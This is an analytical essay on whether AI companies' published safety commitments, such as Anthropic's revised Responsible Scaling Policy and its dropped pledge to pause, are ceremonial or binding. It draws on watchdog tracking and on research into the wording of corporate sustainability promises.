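Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without something very like the policy. Inventing the classifiers was only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same checks. Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. A public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated the work.

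Anthropic also published a report explaining how it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that when someone later proposed changing a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update to the report. This is roughly how aspirational talk is supposed to work. The report made people think about how they would defend a change, even though it did not forbid one.

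The policy also steered effort in directions that Karnofsky is less sure about. The security team focused on limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Employees also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against sophisticated insiders who were allowed to access the weights. A policy that people interpret differently, and that may direct them to the wrong task, isn't working very well, but it still affects what they do.

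Outsiders can't check most of this, and Karnofsky is not neutral, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. His admissions of failure also support his argument that the old policy needed replacing, so they add less to his credibility than such admissions usually would. The classifiers are better evidence because customers encounter them directly.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

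The old policy worked less well for more dangerous models. Its later levels called for safeguards that Anthropic did not know how to build, and the company was supposed to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic dropped this requirement in version 3.0.

One reason was that the thresholds turned out to be much less clear than Anthropic had expected. It says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic could adopt safeguards as a precaution, but it couldn't use evidence like this to persuade other companies and governments to do the same.

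Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be helping by the time the hardest requirements applied, but it says they had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth instead. This left it facing requirements that one company might be unable to meet. It cites a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research institute. The report describes reaching the level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

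Anthropic had left the later levels largely undefined, so it would have been easier to keep its promise on paper by defining them so that they were simple to meet. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This is evidence against the ceremony view, at least in Meyer and Rowan's version, since we would expect an organisation that cared mainly about appearances to keep the clause and weaken its requirements.

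Karnofsky puts more emphasis on flaws in the policy's design. He says that fixing them was the main reason for the rewrite, and that the poor prospects for regulation were not new by February 2026. In his view, the old policy was meant to do three things at once: describe what it would take to make AI safe, provide a framework for assessing risk in public, and push the company to improve its safeguards. Version 3.0 handles each of these separately.

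The policy now has two lists of safeguards. Anthropic plans to adopt the first regardless of what other companies do. The second, more demanding list contains the safeguards Anthropic thinks would manage the risks adequately if the whole industry adopted them.

The public assessments are now called Risk Reports, and Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. They describe what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. They must also address any gap between Anthropic's own measures and its recommendations for the industry. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances, although Karnofsky concedes that this requirement starts only at a very high level of capability. He says the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower, and that Anthropic didn't spend the time to refine it.

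Under the new policy, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. The old policy called for a pause instead. The revision weakened Anthropic's promise about future models, but the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, judged that it did not lower the company's existing safeguards.

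### What a deletion can show

In Karnofsky's account, the promise had begun to constrain Anthropic before the rewrite. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or limiting the models' use so severely that the effect would be similar. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company, and he thought it would do the public little good because other developers would carry on. This created pressure to declare that the models lacked dangerous capabilities, and he felt similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track.

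A clause that everyone planned to ignore would not create this kind of pressure, because staff could have announced that a model had crossed the threshold and carried on as before. It also would not have been worth much trouble to remove, yet Karnofsky started pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year. So a company may delete a commitment because it is about to bind, in which case the deletion is evidence that the commitment mattered.

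However, a company can also delete a clause to avoid the embarrassment of openly breaking it, even if it never meant to comply. The deletion shows that the company no longer wanted to keep the clause, but not that it would have obeyed it. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He thinks pausing alone could be a good idea in some future circumstances, but he doesn't think it wise for Anthropic to commit to that in advance. If Karnofsky is right, the pause clause was not durable, because it would have failed when tested. But it wasn't ceremonial, since it affected how people at Anthropic planned their work and may have made it harder for them to be honest about risks.

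Karnofsky also expects that if a company makes such a promise only to look good, the promise will have little or no effect, and the company will abandon it when it would clearly constrain them. A sincere company and a cynical one might therefore delete the same sentence at about the same time. But the sincere company, unlike the cynical one, should by then have added safeguards because of the promise, assigned staff to enforce it, and perhaps delayed a few launches. A reader would have to look for evidence of these actions outside the policy.

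### Whether the promise was unconditional

Many critics didn't accept that Anthropic had simply learned from experience. One recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. The employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer assurances about not speeding up AI progress, and said it was an explicit commitment to which the critic should hold Anthropic accountable. Another critic had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then commitments, and said that people had made career decisions because of them. Anthropic could have written that it would pause only if its rivals did too, if that was what it meant.

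Anthropic responds that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, and when METR first described them, it suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but is surprised at how few specifics he has seen about who made promises and who relied on them.

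The escape clause helps Anthropic less than it might seem to. METR suggested that a company could carry on if the danger from other developers was unacceptably high and it had exhausted the alternatives, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic never announced this. It rewrote the policy before it needed an exception, and it denies that its current models pose a high risk of catastrophe. Karnofsky thinks that invoking the clause would have alarmed nobody, because the evidence of danger would still have been ambiguous. He may be right, but METR's version made it hard for a company to abandon its promise, and a revision avoids most of that difficulty.

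One of the policy's early defenders argued that the text had stated clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate question. The critics think a company that can remove a condition at any time hasn't committed itself to anything. Karnofsky replies that "at any time" is a poor description, because the process took him a year.

Anthropic is right that the text allowed it to revise its commitments. Its critics are also right that many people took the text as a promise, and that employees had encouraged them to. In the terms that Christensen and colleagues use, a conditional act of speaking drew an unconditional response. Anthropic probably benefited from that response, since a reputation for being bound by its commitments helps a company recruit people who worry about AI.

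Christensen and colleagues also describe re-narration, in which an organisation edits its account of the past to support what it is doing now. Critics could reasonably suspect this when they hear that the old policy was only ever a first version. Karnofsky can point to an earlier essay in which he discussed escape clauses. But in the same essay he describes companies committing to delay development if necessary, without mentioning an exception at that point. The critics' best evidence is private conversations, which are much harder to check than an old policy.

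The dispute also shows a weakness in this view, because creeping commitment depends on critics who take a company at its word. BankTrack could embarrass the banks because the banks accepted that they had made a commitment. When a company tells its critics that its promise was always open to revision, they have less to hold it to next time.

### Goals in place of promises

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's attempt to keep the part of the old policy that worked. It sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy, which Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and says it will grade openly. Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly declared a goal. Missing a Roadmap goal would still embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in their performance reviews. He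 compares the change to running a race, where you may get a faster time by trying for a personal record than for a world record. But he admits there has been much discussion inside Anthropic about whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments, and that he can't be confident it will work.

Some of the goals would be hard to fail. Anthropic can meet its goal of launching "moonshot" research projects on information security just by starting them, whatever they discover. It also wants to develop a method of attacking its own systems that beats the combined efforts of the hundreds of people who have taken part in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws in those systems. Anthropic could try hard to do this and still fall short, so this goal is a better test of whether the Roadmap pushes the company to do anything difficult.

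A high completion rate in Anthropic's archive of Roadmap goals would not mean much by itself, because the team chose goals partly by asking the people who would do the work whether the goals were achievable. The reasons for delaying or shrinking a goal should be more revealing, although they come from Anthropic itself. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to change a goal as its understanding improves, but says it will try to avoid making one less ambitious "because we simply can't execute".

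Christensen and colleagues call it deferment when an organisation postpones a goal but continues to profess it. They see some value in this, because a company that explains a delay has acknowledged what it ought to be doing, and critics can ask for a new date. A delayed Roadmap goal has therefore not necessarily failed. But if the dates keep moving and nobody outside the company objects, the goal begins to look like Brunsson's equality council.

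Karnofsky hopes that other companies will adopt similar policies. He admits that nothing in the text forces a company to write a good Roadmap or Risk Report, and that a company with no interest in safety could fill both with easy goals and reassuring language. He expects employees who care about safety to produce good versions at some companies, and outsiders to compare the results and put pressure on the rest. It took about four years and a network of 36 campaigning organisations to get the banks that adopted the Equator Principles even to begin talking like their critics.

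## The view that revisions form a track record, and what divides the three views

The campaigners who watched the Equator banks recorded what the banks had promised, and other groups now do the same for AI companies. Their work supports a third view of revised promises, that a company's past revisions are the best public guide to its next ones. On this view, it hardly matters whether the company was sincere, because either way outsiders have learned that it drops promises when they become hard to keep.

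### Why past revisions might predict the next one

Outsiders can read successive versions of a company's policy, though they can't see its internal test results or the arguments among its executives. They often also know what pressure led the company to change the policy, and that pressure usually remains. Gallagher expects it to grow with the money at stake. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The competitors haven't stopped, so Anthropic is under much the same pressure to drop its other expensive promises.

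A company may also learn from its own revisions. If it drops a promise and loses no important customers, employees or investors, dropping the next one seems less risky.

This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has yet shown that it yields good forecasts. Most of the companies have revised their frameworks only a few times, which is a short record to predict from. Companies also change leaders, and new leaders may not behave like the old ones.

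### Watchtower

The Midas Project is a donation-funded nonprofit founded in early 2024, and most of its campaigners are volunteers. It runs a dashboard called Watchtower, which lists changes to AI companies' safety policies and cases where the group believes a company has violated one. Gallagher sorts the companies' failures into three kinds: evading a rule, ignoring it and changing it.

Midas looks for violations by comparing a company's framework with what the company reports about a new model, and sometimes asks the company to explain the difference. The result can depend on how one reads a sentence. In February 2026, Midas accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said Midas had misread it.

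Midas also catches changes that a company hasn't announced. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary commitments it made under the Biden administration in 2023. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour them. If so, the deletion changed nothing in practice, but the public gained a new statement from a founder that it might not have had if nobody had been watching the page.

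Midas is openly a campaigning group. When it finds backtracking, it tries to mobilise employees, customers and other organisations until the company gives way. Its executive director, Tyler Johnston, went on a podcast run by the Future of Life Institute, another watchdog, to discuss using the tactics of animal rights groups on AI companies. A group like this has more reason to look for broken promises than for kept ones. But it has also praised several companies for addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, according to a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

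The larger problem for forecasting is that a list of violations doesn't show how many promises came under pressure. A company with ten entries on Watchtower might have broken ten of twelve such promises, or ten of two hundred. The entries therefore can't provide a rate, but they are still useful because a reader can check each one against the company's documents.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is less exposed to this problem because it covers a company's whole approach to safety. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using material available up to 3 June. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter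 grades in six areas, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Index has weaknesses as evidence. The institute can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. The experts also worked from staff-written summaries that already described Google DeepMind as less committed to pausing than before, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than if all seven had reached it independently. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns.

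The finding that matters most here is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Readers don't have to trust the panel on this, because the institute quotes the old and new wording. The changes vary in size:

- Google DeepMind's first framework said that in some circumstances "we would put on hold further deployment or development". Version 2.0 said that its response "may involve" doing so, and version 3.0 dropped the idea.
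- Meta replaced the instruction "Stop" at its highest threshold with "Develop with Mitigations".
- Anthropic now commits to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- OpenAI still promises to halt development of a model that reaches its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, provided that it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise and its own safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

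Anthropic probably did not start the trend of weakening safety commitments, although one expert thought its retreat had undermined safety frameworks in general. Google DeepMind had softened its pledge by February 2025 and dropped it that September, and OpenAI added its exception in April 2025. Anthropic's rewrite came in February 2026, and only Meta's came later.

When four leading companies weaken the same kind of promise, readers can learn a good deal from the record about promises to pause, but it doesn't help them choose between the four companies. The type of clause may predict revision better than the company does. That would be a difficulty for the track-record view, at least the version that treats a history of revisions as a sign of a company's character. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026, which came too late to be included in the Index, is also a difficulty, since a reader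 who relied on OpenAI's record of weakening its promises might not have expected any pause.

### Whether tracking promises rewards silence

If broken promises bring bad publicity, a company can best avoid it by promising nothing, or something too vague to break. A company that makes ten real commitments and breaks two is probably safer than one that makes none, but only the first can appear on a list of violations. The four companies in the Index's finding about retreat are there partly because they once pledged to pause. Mistral and DeepSeek have published no framework, so they had no such pledge to weaken.

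The watchdogs reply that they penalise silence too. Midas measures companies against industry norms as well as their own policies, and its Seoul Tracker graded companies on whether they had delivered the frameworks they promised at the summit. In the Index, the four companies without a framework got a D- or an F in that area. Anthropic got a B-, the highest grade, even though its retreat drew some of the harshest comments. Its overall grade was the same as in the previous edition, which came out before the company dropped its promise to pause. A company that looked only at its grades would have no reason to withdraw its framework, and might even conclude that weakening it would barely affect those grades.

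Bad press is also a penalty, though. Axios put the retreat from pledges in its headline, and a company may care more about that headline than about getting a D instead of a B-.

The reply also works less well against vagueness. After reading the first round of frameworks, Johnston complained that they differed mainly in how vague they could be while claiming to manage risks. A vague framework earns a better grade than no framework, and it gives Midas fewer chances to catch the company breaking a promise than a precise one would. Watchdogs could grade companies separately for making a promise and for keeping it, so that a company always does better by promising something than by staying silent. But this would give credit for promises that require little, which is how ceremonial commitments survive. The Index already does a little of this, having given companies without frameworks some credit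 for signing general pledges that one of the experts dismissed as generic.

### What each view predicts

The three views often agree about what could happen to a clause. They differ over how often it should happen, and at which companies.

| Observation | Mostly ceremony | Guidance that companies revise | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clause survives untested | Expected, because the clause costs nothing to keep | Expected, and the company should have assigned staff or money to it | Expected at nearly every company, so it adds little to the record |
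| A clause survives a costly test | Rare, and mostly when outsiders are watching | Fairly common where staff have built routines around the clause | Common at companies that have kept costly promises before |
| A company weakens a clause shortly before its trigger | Common if someone is about to check, otherwise the company works around the clause | Happens when the clause proves unworkable, and the safeguards it produced remain | Common at companies that have done it before |
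| A company weakens a clause without announcing it | Common, because an announcement would spoil the appearance | Rare for important clauses, because a company that has learned something can explain it | Repeated by the same companies |
| A clause becomes more specific | Common for procedures and reports, rare for conditions that would stop a launch | Common for both, as staff learn what works | A good sign only if the company has kept its specific clauses before |

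A single event can fit all three views. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it removed a condition that could have stopped a launch and added more reporting, as the ceremony view would predict. It also kept its existing safeguards, as GovAI noted, which fits the second view. A watchdog would see the change as weakening a central promise, and as a reason to expect similar changes.

How a company changes a commitment may matter more than the change itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the honesty of Anthropic's rewrite but regretted its content. He argued that officially giving up a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later, and especially more than silently changing the policy right before a release. Anyone recording revisions should therefore note when each one happened and whether the company announced it, since a count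 alone would not distinguish Anthropic's rewrite from a quiet edit just before a launch.

### How much each observation should count

A short calculation shows why some of these observations should count far more than others. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real rates.

Suppose a reader thinks a clause is equally likely to be durable or ceremonial, so the odds are 1 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the reader should update these odds by multiplying them by a ratio:

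new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the clause is durable ÷ chance of the evidence if it is ceremonial)

The first case is a quiet year, in which the company gives up nothing by keeping the clause. Companies occasionally rewrite even harmless text, so suppose a durable clause survives such a year 95% of the time and a ceremonial one 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so surviving the year raises the probability that the clause is durable from 50% to 51%. Ten quiet years in a row would raise it only to 63%, even if each year counted as independent evidence.

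Suppose the clause faces a test in which keeping it would hurt the company. Suppose also that durable clauses pass 80% of the time, since even a company that means what it says may find a clause too damaging to keep. Ceremonial ones pass 20% of the time, perhaps because the company had another reason to do what the clause requires. The ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.20, or 4, so a pass raises the probability that the clause is durable from 50% to 80%, and a failure lowers it to 20%. It would take about 26 quiet years to raise the probability as much as one pass does.

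The test must be one that a ceremonial clause would probably fail. If the whole industry is watching and complying requires little sacrifice, a company that cares only about its image might pass 60% of the time. The ratio then falls to 0.80 ÷ 0.60, and a pass raises the probability only to 57%. OpenAI's pause was short and public, so it is probably closer to this case than to the previous one.

When a company weakens a clause just before it would apply, the change is harder to interpret because the clause is never tested. The clause didn't last, but it may have influenced the company until then. This example again starts from even odds that it did, and assumes that companies weaken 20% of influential clauses just before they would apply. The result depends on how companies treat clauses they never intended to follow. If they weaken 40% of those clauses to avoid an open breach, the probability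 that this clause had been influential falls to 33%. If they weaken only 10%, and usually leave such clauses in place and ignore them, the probability rises to 67%. The same change can therefore count for or against the company, depending on a practice that outsiders can't easily observe.

The track-record view has an advantage here for forecasting, because it can predict the next revision without settling the company's motive. If a company has weakened two clauses shortly before they applied, a third that is about to apply looks vulnerable too. But this forecast doesn't show whether the promises did any good while they lasted.

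### Where the views part

The three views disagree about whether wording predicts conduct. If published commitments are mostly ceremony, precise wording about procedures shows only that outsiders like it. If commitments guide companies, precision should help, because an employee can hold a manager to "thirty days" more easily than to "adequate time". Someone who holds the track-record view would want to know which company wrote the commitment before drawing conclusions from its wording.

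The three views also imply different patterns of revision. If commitments are mostly ceremony, revisions should cluster around new laws and outside investigations. If companies learn from their policies, they should revise them after tests and incidents and be able to say what they learned. The track-record view is right only if companies differ from one another in a lasting way. It would be wrong if companies that quietly weakened clauses in one year were no more likely than the rest to break promises in the next.

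The most direct evidence is how companies act when keeping a commitment is against their interests, and each view predicts different exceptions where they keep it anyway. If commitments are ceremonial, companies should keep them mainly when outsiders are watching. If commitments guide a company, it should keep them where it has given people the job of enforcing them. If track records are reliable, the same few companies should keep their word repeatedly, including on promises that their rivals have dropped.

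Legal penalties could change all these answers. They might give a company's safety staff a stronger argument against a manager who wants to skip a test, or lead its lawyers to cut the text down to what the company can easily prove it did. Gallagher complains that current laws don't stop companies from weakening a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. If that is right, a penalty for breaking a commitment also gives a company a reason to rewrite it early.

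## Can the wording of a corporate promise show whether it will be kept?

Most of the evidence on whether wording predicts conduct comes from corporate sustainability reports. Thousands of companies publish promises about the environment and their workers, and researchers can often check independently what those companies did. Some have compared the grammar used by companies that keep their promises with the grammar used by those that don't, and others have used language models to identify vague promises. One group checked whether companies had kept their promises once they fell due, without analyzing the wording.

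### The grammar of companies that follow through

In *The Grammar of Decoupling*, Crilly, Hansen and Zollo (2016) analysed the grammar of 261 interviews from a field study of 12 multinational corporations and their stakeholders. They compared implementing firms, which carry out their sustainability policies, with decoupling firms, which largely don't. Both kinds of firm covered the same points, but the implementing firms used more complex language.

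This comparison depends on knowing which firms carried out their policies and which did so only partly. The 2016 study appears to draw on fieldwork that Crilly and the same two colleagues described in 2012, when they classified 17 firms. They started with scores from three agencies that rate companies' social performance. They grouped the firms into pairs and threes with the same industry, size and geographic reach, so that each group had at least one firm of each kind. Finally, they checked the ratings against company documents and interviews with executives.

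The method is sensible but not fully independent of what the companies say. The agencies gave credit for how visible social responsibility was in a company's documents, as well as for complying with standards. And if the interviews used for the grammatical analysis also helped to confirm the classification, some executives may have seemed more credible to the researchers because they spoke in careful, qualified sentences.

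Crilly explains the differences to business readers in *Weasel words*. His warning signs are heavy use of "and", "we", the future tense and the subjunctive. The word "and" lets a company claim two things without admitting that they conflict, as in "We will do well for shareholders and for the planet." An implementing firm might instead promise to protect its shareholders' interests, "but not at the cost of the environment". The firm then admits that the two aims can conflict and says that the environment comes first. Implementing firms also use more words like "if", "not" and "never", which mark what a statement excludes.

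The theory is that grammar reflects how managers think about a problem. A manager who has tried to cut a factory's emissions knows where the policy is hard to carry out and tends to mention the exceptions when she talks about it, while someone who has only approved the policy has none to mention. But Crilly thinks some decoupling firms simply lack expertise and aren't lying.

Crilly and colleagues found that specialists could detect the difference, while generalists and people with conflicts of interest could not. Crilly's example of a generalist is a fund manager with too much to read. He thinks single-issue groups are best placed to tell the firms apart, because even a large foundation may rely on a company's own publications if it works on many causes at once. But single-issue groups probably also know more about what the firms are doing, so it is hard to be sure they are responding to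 the grammar.

### Two studies that disagree about the future

Conrad and Holtbrügge (2021), in *Antecedents of corporate misconduct*, compared the sustainability reports of eight car and aircraft manufacturers. They used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts how often a text uses words from preset categories. Like Crilly and colleagues, they found that decoupling firms used less complex language. They also found that these firms referred to the future less often, whereas Crilly treats frequent use of the future tense as a danger sign.

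The two accounts disagree about which way this marker points, but Crilly and colleagues studied how people spoke in interviews, while Conrad and Holtbrügge studied published reports, which companies can edit. An executive who is asked what the firm has done may fall back on "we will" if it has done little. The writer of a report doesn't have to answer that question and can fill the page with present-tense statements about the company's values.

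Both findings could be true of the same company, because Conrad and Holtbrügge found that decoupling firms made fewer references to the past as well as to the future. Suppose an implementing firm's report refers to the past 30 times and to the future 15 times, while a decoupling firm's report refers to the past 10 times and to the future 8 times. The decoupling firm mentions the future less often, but the future makes up 44% of its references to time, compared with 33% for the implementing firm. This would fit Crilly's worry that decoupling firms talk about plans because they have few results.

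A simpler explanation is that tense is a poor marker. Holtbrügge and Conrad had already examined the question in *Decoupling in CSR reports* (2020), a study of the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker used software to cheat on emissions tests. They found that verb tense had an ambiguous influence or none. Some of their other results also differed between that study and the later one. The table shows how decoupling firms' language differed from that of implementing firms.

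| Feature | Crilly | Holtbrügge and Conrad, 2020 | Conrad and Holtbrügge, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| References to the future | More | No clear difference in verb tense | Fewer |
| Length of sentences | – | Longer | Shorter |
| Conjunctions | More "and", fewer words that exclude | – | Fewer overall |
| References to themselves | More "we" | – | More |
| Informal language | – | No clear difference | More |
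| Words about risk and anxiety | – | Fewer | Fewer |

The results for conjunctions are compatible, because an overall count combines "and" with "if" and "but". The results for sentence length conflict, though with only eight firms, one or two unusual reports could reverse a result like this. The result for avoiding words about risk was the same in both of the pair's studies, so this avoidance may be a better marker than tense.

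A larger test gave mixed results. In the master's thesis *Encoding responsibility*, Venegoni (2017) examined 1,257 letters from the chief executives of 234 companies. Companies whose letters used more excluding language tended to have better environmental ratings, as Crilly and colleagues would predict. But companies whose letters used more including language, which is associated with decoupling, tended to have better social ratings. Venegoni suggests this is partly because social programmes are fuzzier. That may be right, but then a reader would need to know whether AI safety is more like an environmental or a social issue before using the marker, and nobody has worked that out.

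### Scoring a promise with a language model

A more direct approach is to check whether a promise contains anything definite. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) did this in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, using ClimateBERT, a language model further trained on about two million paragraphs of climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. They trained one version of it to identify paragraphs that state a commitment or action on climate change, and another to identify paragraphs that are specific.

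They combined the two answers into a cheap-talk index for each annual report:

cheap-talk index = commitment paragraphs that are not specific ÷ all commitment paragraphs

An index of 0 means that every commitment is specific, and an index of 1 means that none is.

The score is the share of a report's commitment paragraphs that are vague, so a report with 20 commitment paragraphs, 8 of them vague, scores 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. A paragraph consisting only of the sentence "We will cut emissions from our factories by 30% between 2020 and 2030" counts as a commitment because the company says what it will do. It counts as specific because it names the source of the emissions, the size of the cut and the dates. It therefore adds one to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. "We are committed to a low-carbon future" would add one to both because it is a vague commitment.

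Despite its name, the index measures only how vague the promises are, so a company that promises a 30% cut and does nothing gets a perfect score of 0. The researchers separately tested whether vague promises go with bad conduct, using 14,584 annual reports from the roughly 1,500 large companies in the MSCI World share index, covering 2010 to 2020.

In a presentation of the study, Bingler and colleagues reported no clear link between the index and growth in emissions over the whole period. From 2017 to 2020, however, companies with vaguer commitments increased their total emissions more. But total emissions include those of a company's suppliers and customers, which are hard to measure. For emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, the link was significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The statistical model explained only about 7% of the variation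 in the growth of total emissions, even with country, sector and year taken into account. Companies with vaguer reports might be slightly more likely to have growing emissions, but vagueness is weak evidence about any one company.

The results on outside pressure were more consistent. Climate Action 100+ is a group of investors that presses selected companies on climate change. The companies it targeted scored about 0.06 lower on the index than comparable companies, or 0.04 lower after the researchers allowed for financial differences. Companies that publicly supported a set of voluntary disclosure recommendations scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher. Clearer promises were therefore associated with investor pressure, but not with support for the voluntary recommendations. The investors may have chosen companies that were already clearer, so this doesn't prove that their pressure helped.

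Companies with more environmental controversies also tended to have higher scores, meaning vaguer promises, and companies with high scores in one year tended to have slightly more controversy the next.

### When every report sounds the same

Specific wording can't distinguish between companies if nearly all of them use it. Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (*Discourse vs emissions*, 2025) ran the ClimateBERT classifiers on reports from 828 companies listed in the United States. They counted a report as committed if more than 40% of its climate paragraphs stated a commitment, and used the same cut-off for specificity. By this standard, 716 companies were committed, and 595 of those were also specific.

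The share of companies with specific reports rose from 66% in the group with the lowest direct emissions to 100% in the group with the highest, probably because large polluters face more scrutiny and can afford more people to write their reports. Hassani and colleagues also tried to estimate companies' emissions from features of the reports' text, but concluded that this wasn't feasible without performance data because the reports were too similar.

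That failure is less damaging to the idea of reading promises closely than it sounds. A company's emissions depend heavily on its size and industry, so text might reveal nothing about how much a company pollutes and still help to predict whether it will meet its target. The study also used one report per company, so it couldn't follow promises over time. (Its figures on net-zero pledges are best ignored, because its rule for labelling them seems to have two labels swapped.)

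A text measure can also appear to work when it is actually measuring something else about the company. Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026), in *Measuring climate credibility?*, divided each company's growth in emissions by how often its executives had mentioned climate change in the previous year's calls with investors. They tested whether companies with a high ratio got less of their debt from banks, perhaps because banks were wary of them or because the companies wanted to avoid banks' scrutiny.

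In comparisons of companies within the same industry, the wording of a promise seemed to show whether it would be kept. But the association shrank by about four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant after accounting for lasting differences between companies, which in effect meant comparing each company with itself in other years. Most of the original pattern probably came from stable traits, such as a company's style of disclosure or its policy on borrowing.

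The same thing could happen with the wording of promises. If careful companies both write carefully and behave well, their wording would help a reader compare companies. But a company that replaced a precise sentence with a vague one wouldn't necessarily be about to behave worse.

### What happened to the targets for 2020

*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, by Lu, Kim and Jiang, examines what 1,041 companies did when their emissions targets came due in 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. Each target had a number and a date, so it would count as specific on most definitions.

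Of the 1,041 companies, 633 met their targets and 88 missed them. The researchers could find no outcome for the other 320 (31%). Some had moved the target to a later date, and others had stopped reporting on it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes a similar case at Finnair, Finland's national airline. In 2017 Finnair said that by 2020 it would lower the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels. When 2020 came, its financial statements didn't mention that target but contained two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

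Lu and colleagues could check 117 of the companies whose targets had disappeared, all of which had promised to cut their absolute emissions. Of these, 63% would have missed their targets, compared with 12% of companies that reported an outcome. A disappearing target was therefore a bad sign, although more than a third of the 117 companies seem to have dropped a target they would have met.

If the 117 companies were typical of all 320, then about 290 of the 1,041 companies (28%) missed their targets, more than twice the rate among companies that reported. About 70% of the companies that missed would have failed to report the outcome, compared with 16% of those that succeeded, so a missing report would more than quadruple the odds that a company had missed its target. None of the grammatical markers has evidence this strong. The 117 may not be typical, though, since companies with other kinds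 of target could have done better or worse.

There is also reason for caution about the 633 successes, because some companies may have chosen easy targets and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020.

The failures drew little attention. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of these acknowledged that the target was incomplete, and only 16 used words like "missing" or "fail to achieve". None of the 88 companies issued a press release about missing its target. The media covered three of the failures, all of which the companies had already admitted in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that had disappeared.

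They also found no significant reaction to missed targets in share prices, trading volumes, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings. But new targets got plenty of attention, and rating agencies viewed them favourably. Precision is therefore a weak sign of sincerity, because a company could make a precise promise, get credit for it and miss the target with no measurable penalty.

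### From emissions to AI safety

The twelve companies with safety frameworks are too few for a search through dozens of language features. A researcher who tested 80 kinds of word on them should expect about four to pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Chortareas and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing each company with itself, but that requires many observations of each one, and most AI companies have published only a few versions of their frameworks.

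The lack of an outside measure of conduct is probably a bigger problem. Emissions data are imperfect, and companies report much of them themselves, but there are shared definitions of what to count, and outsiders can produce their own estimates. AI safety has no unit equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the developer usually runs its own tests and judges the results.

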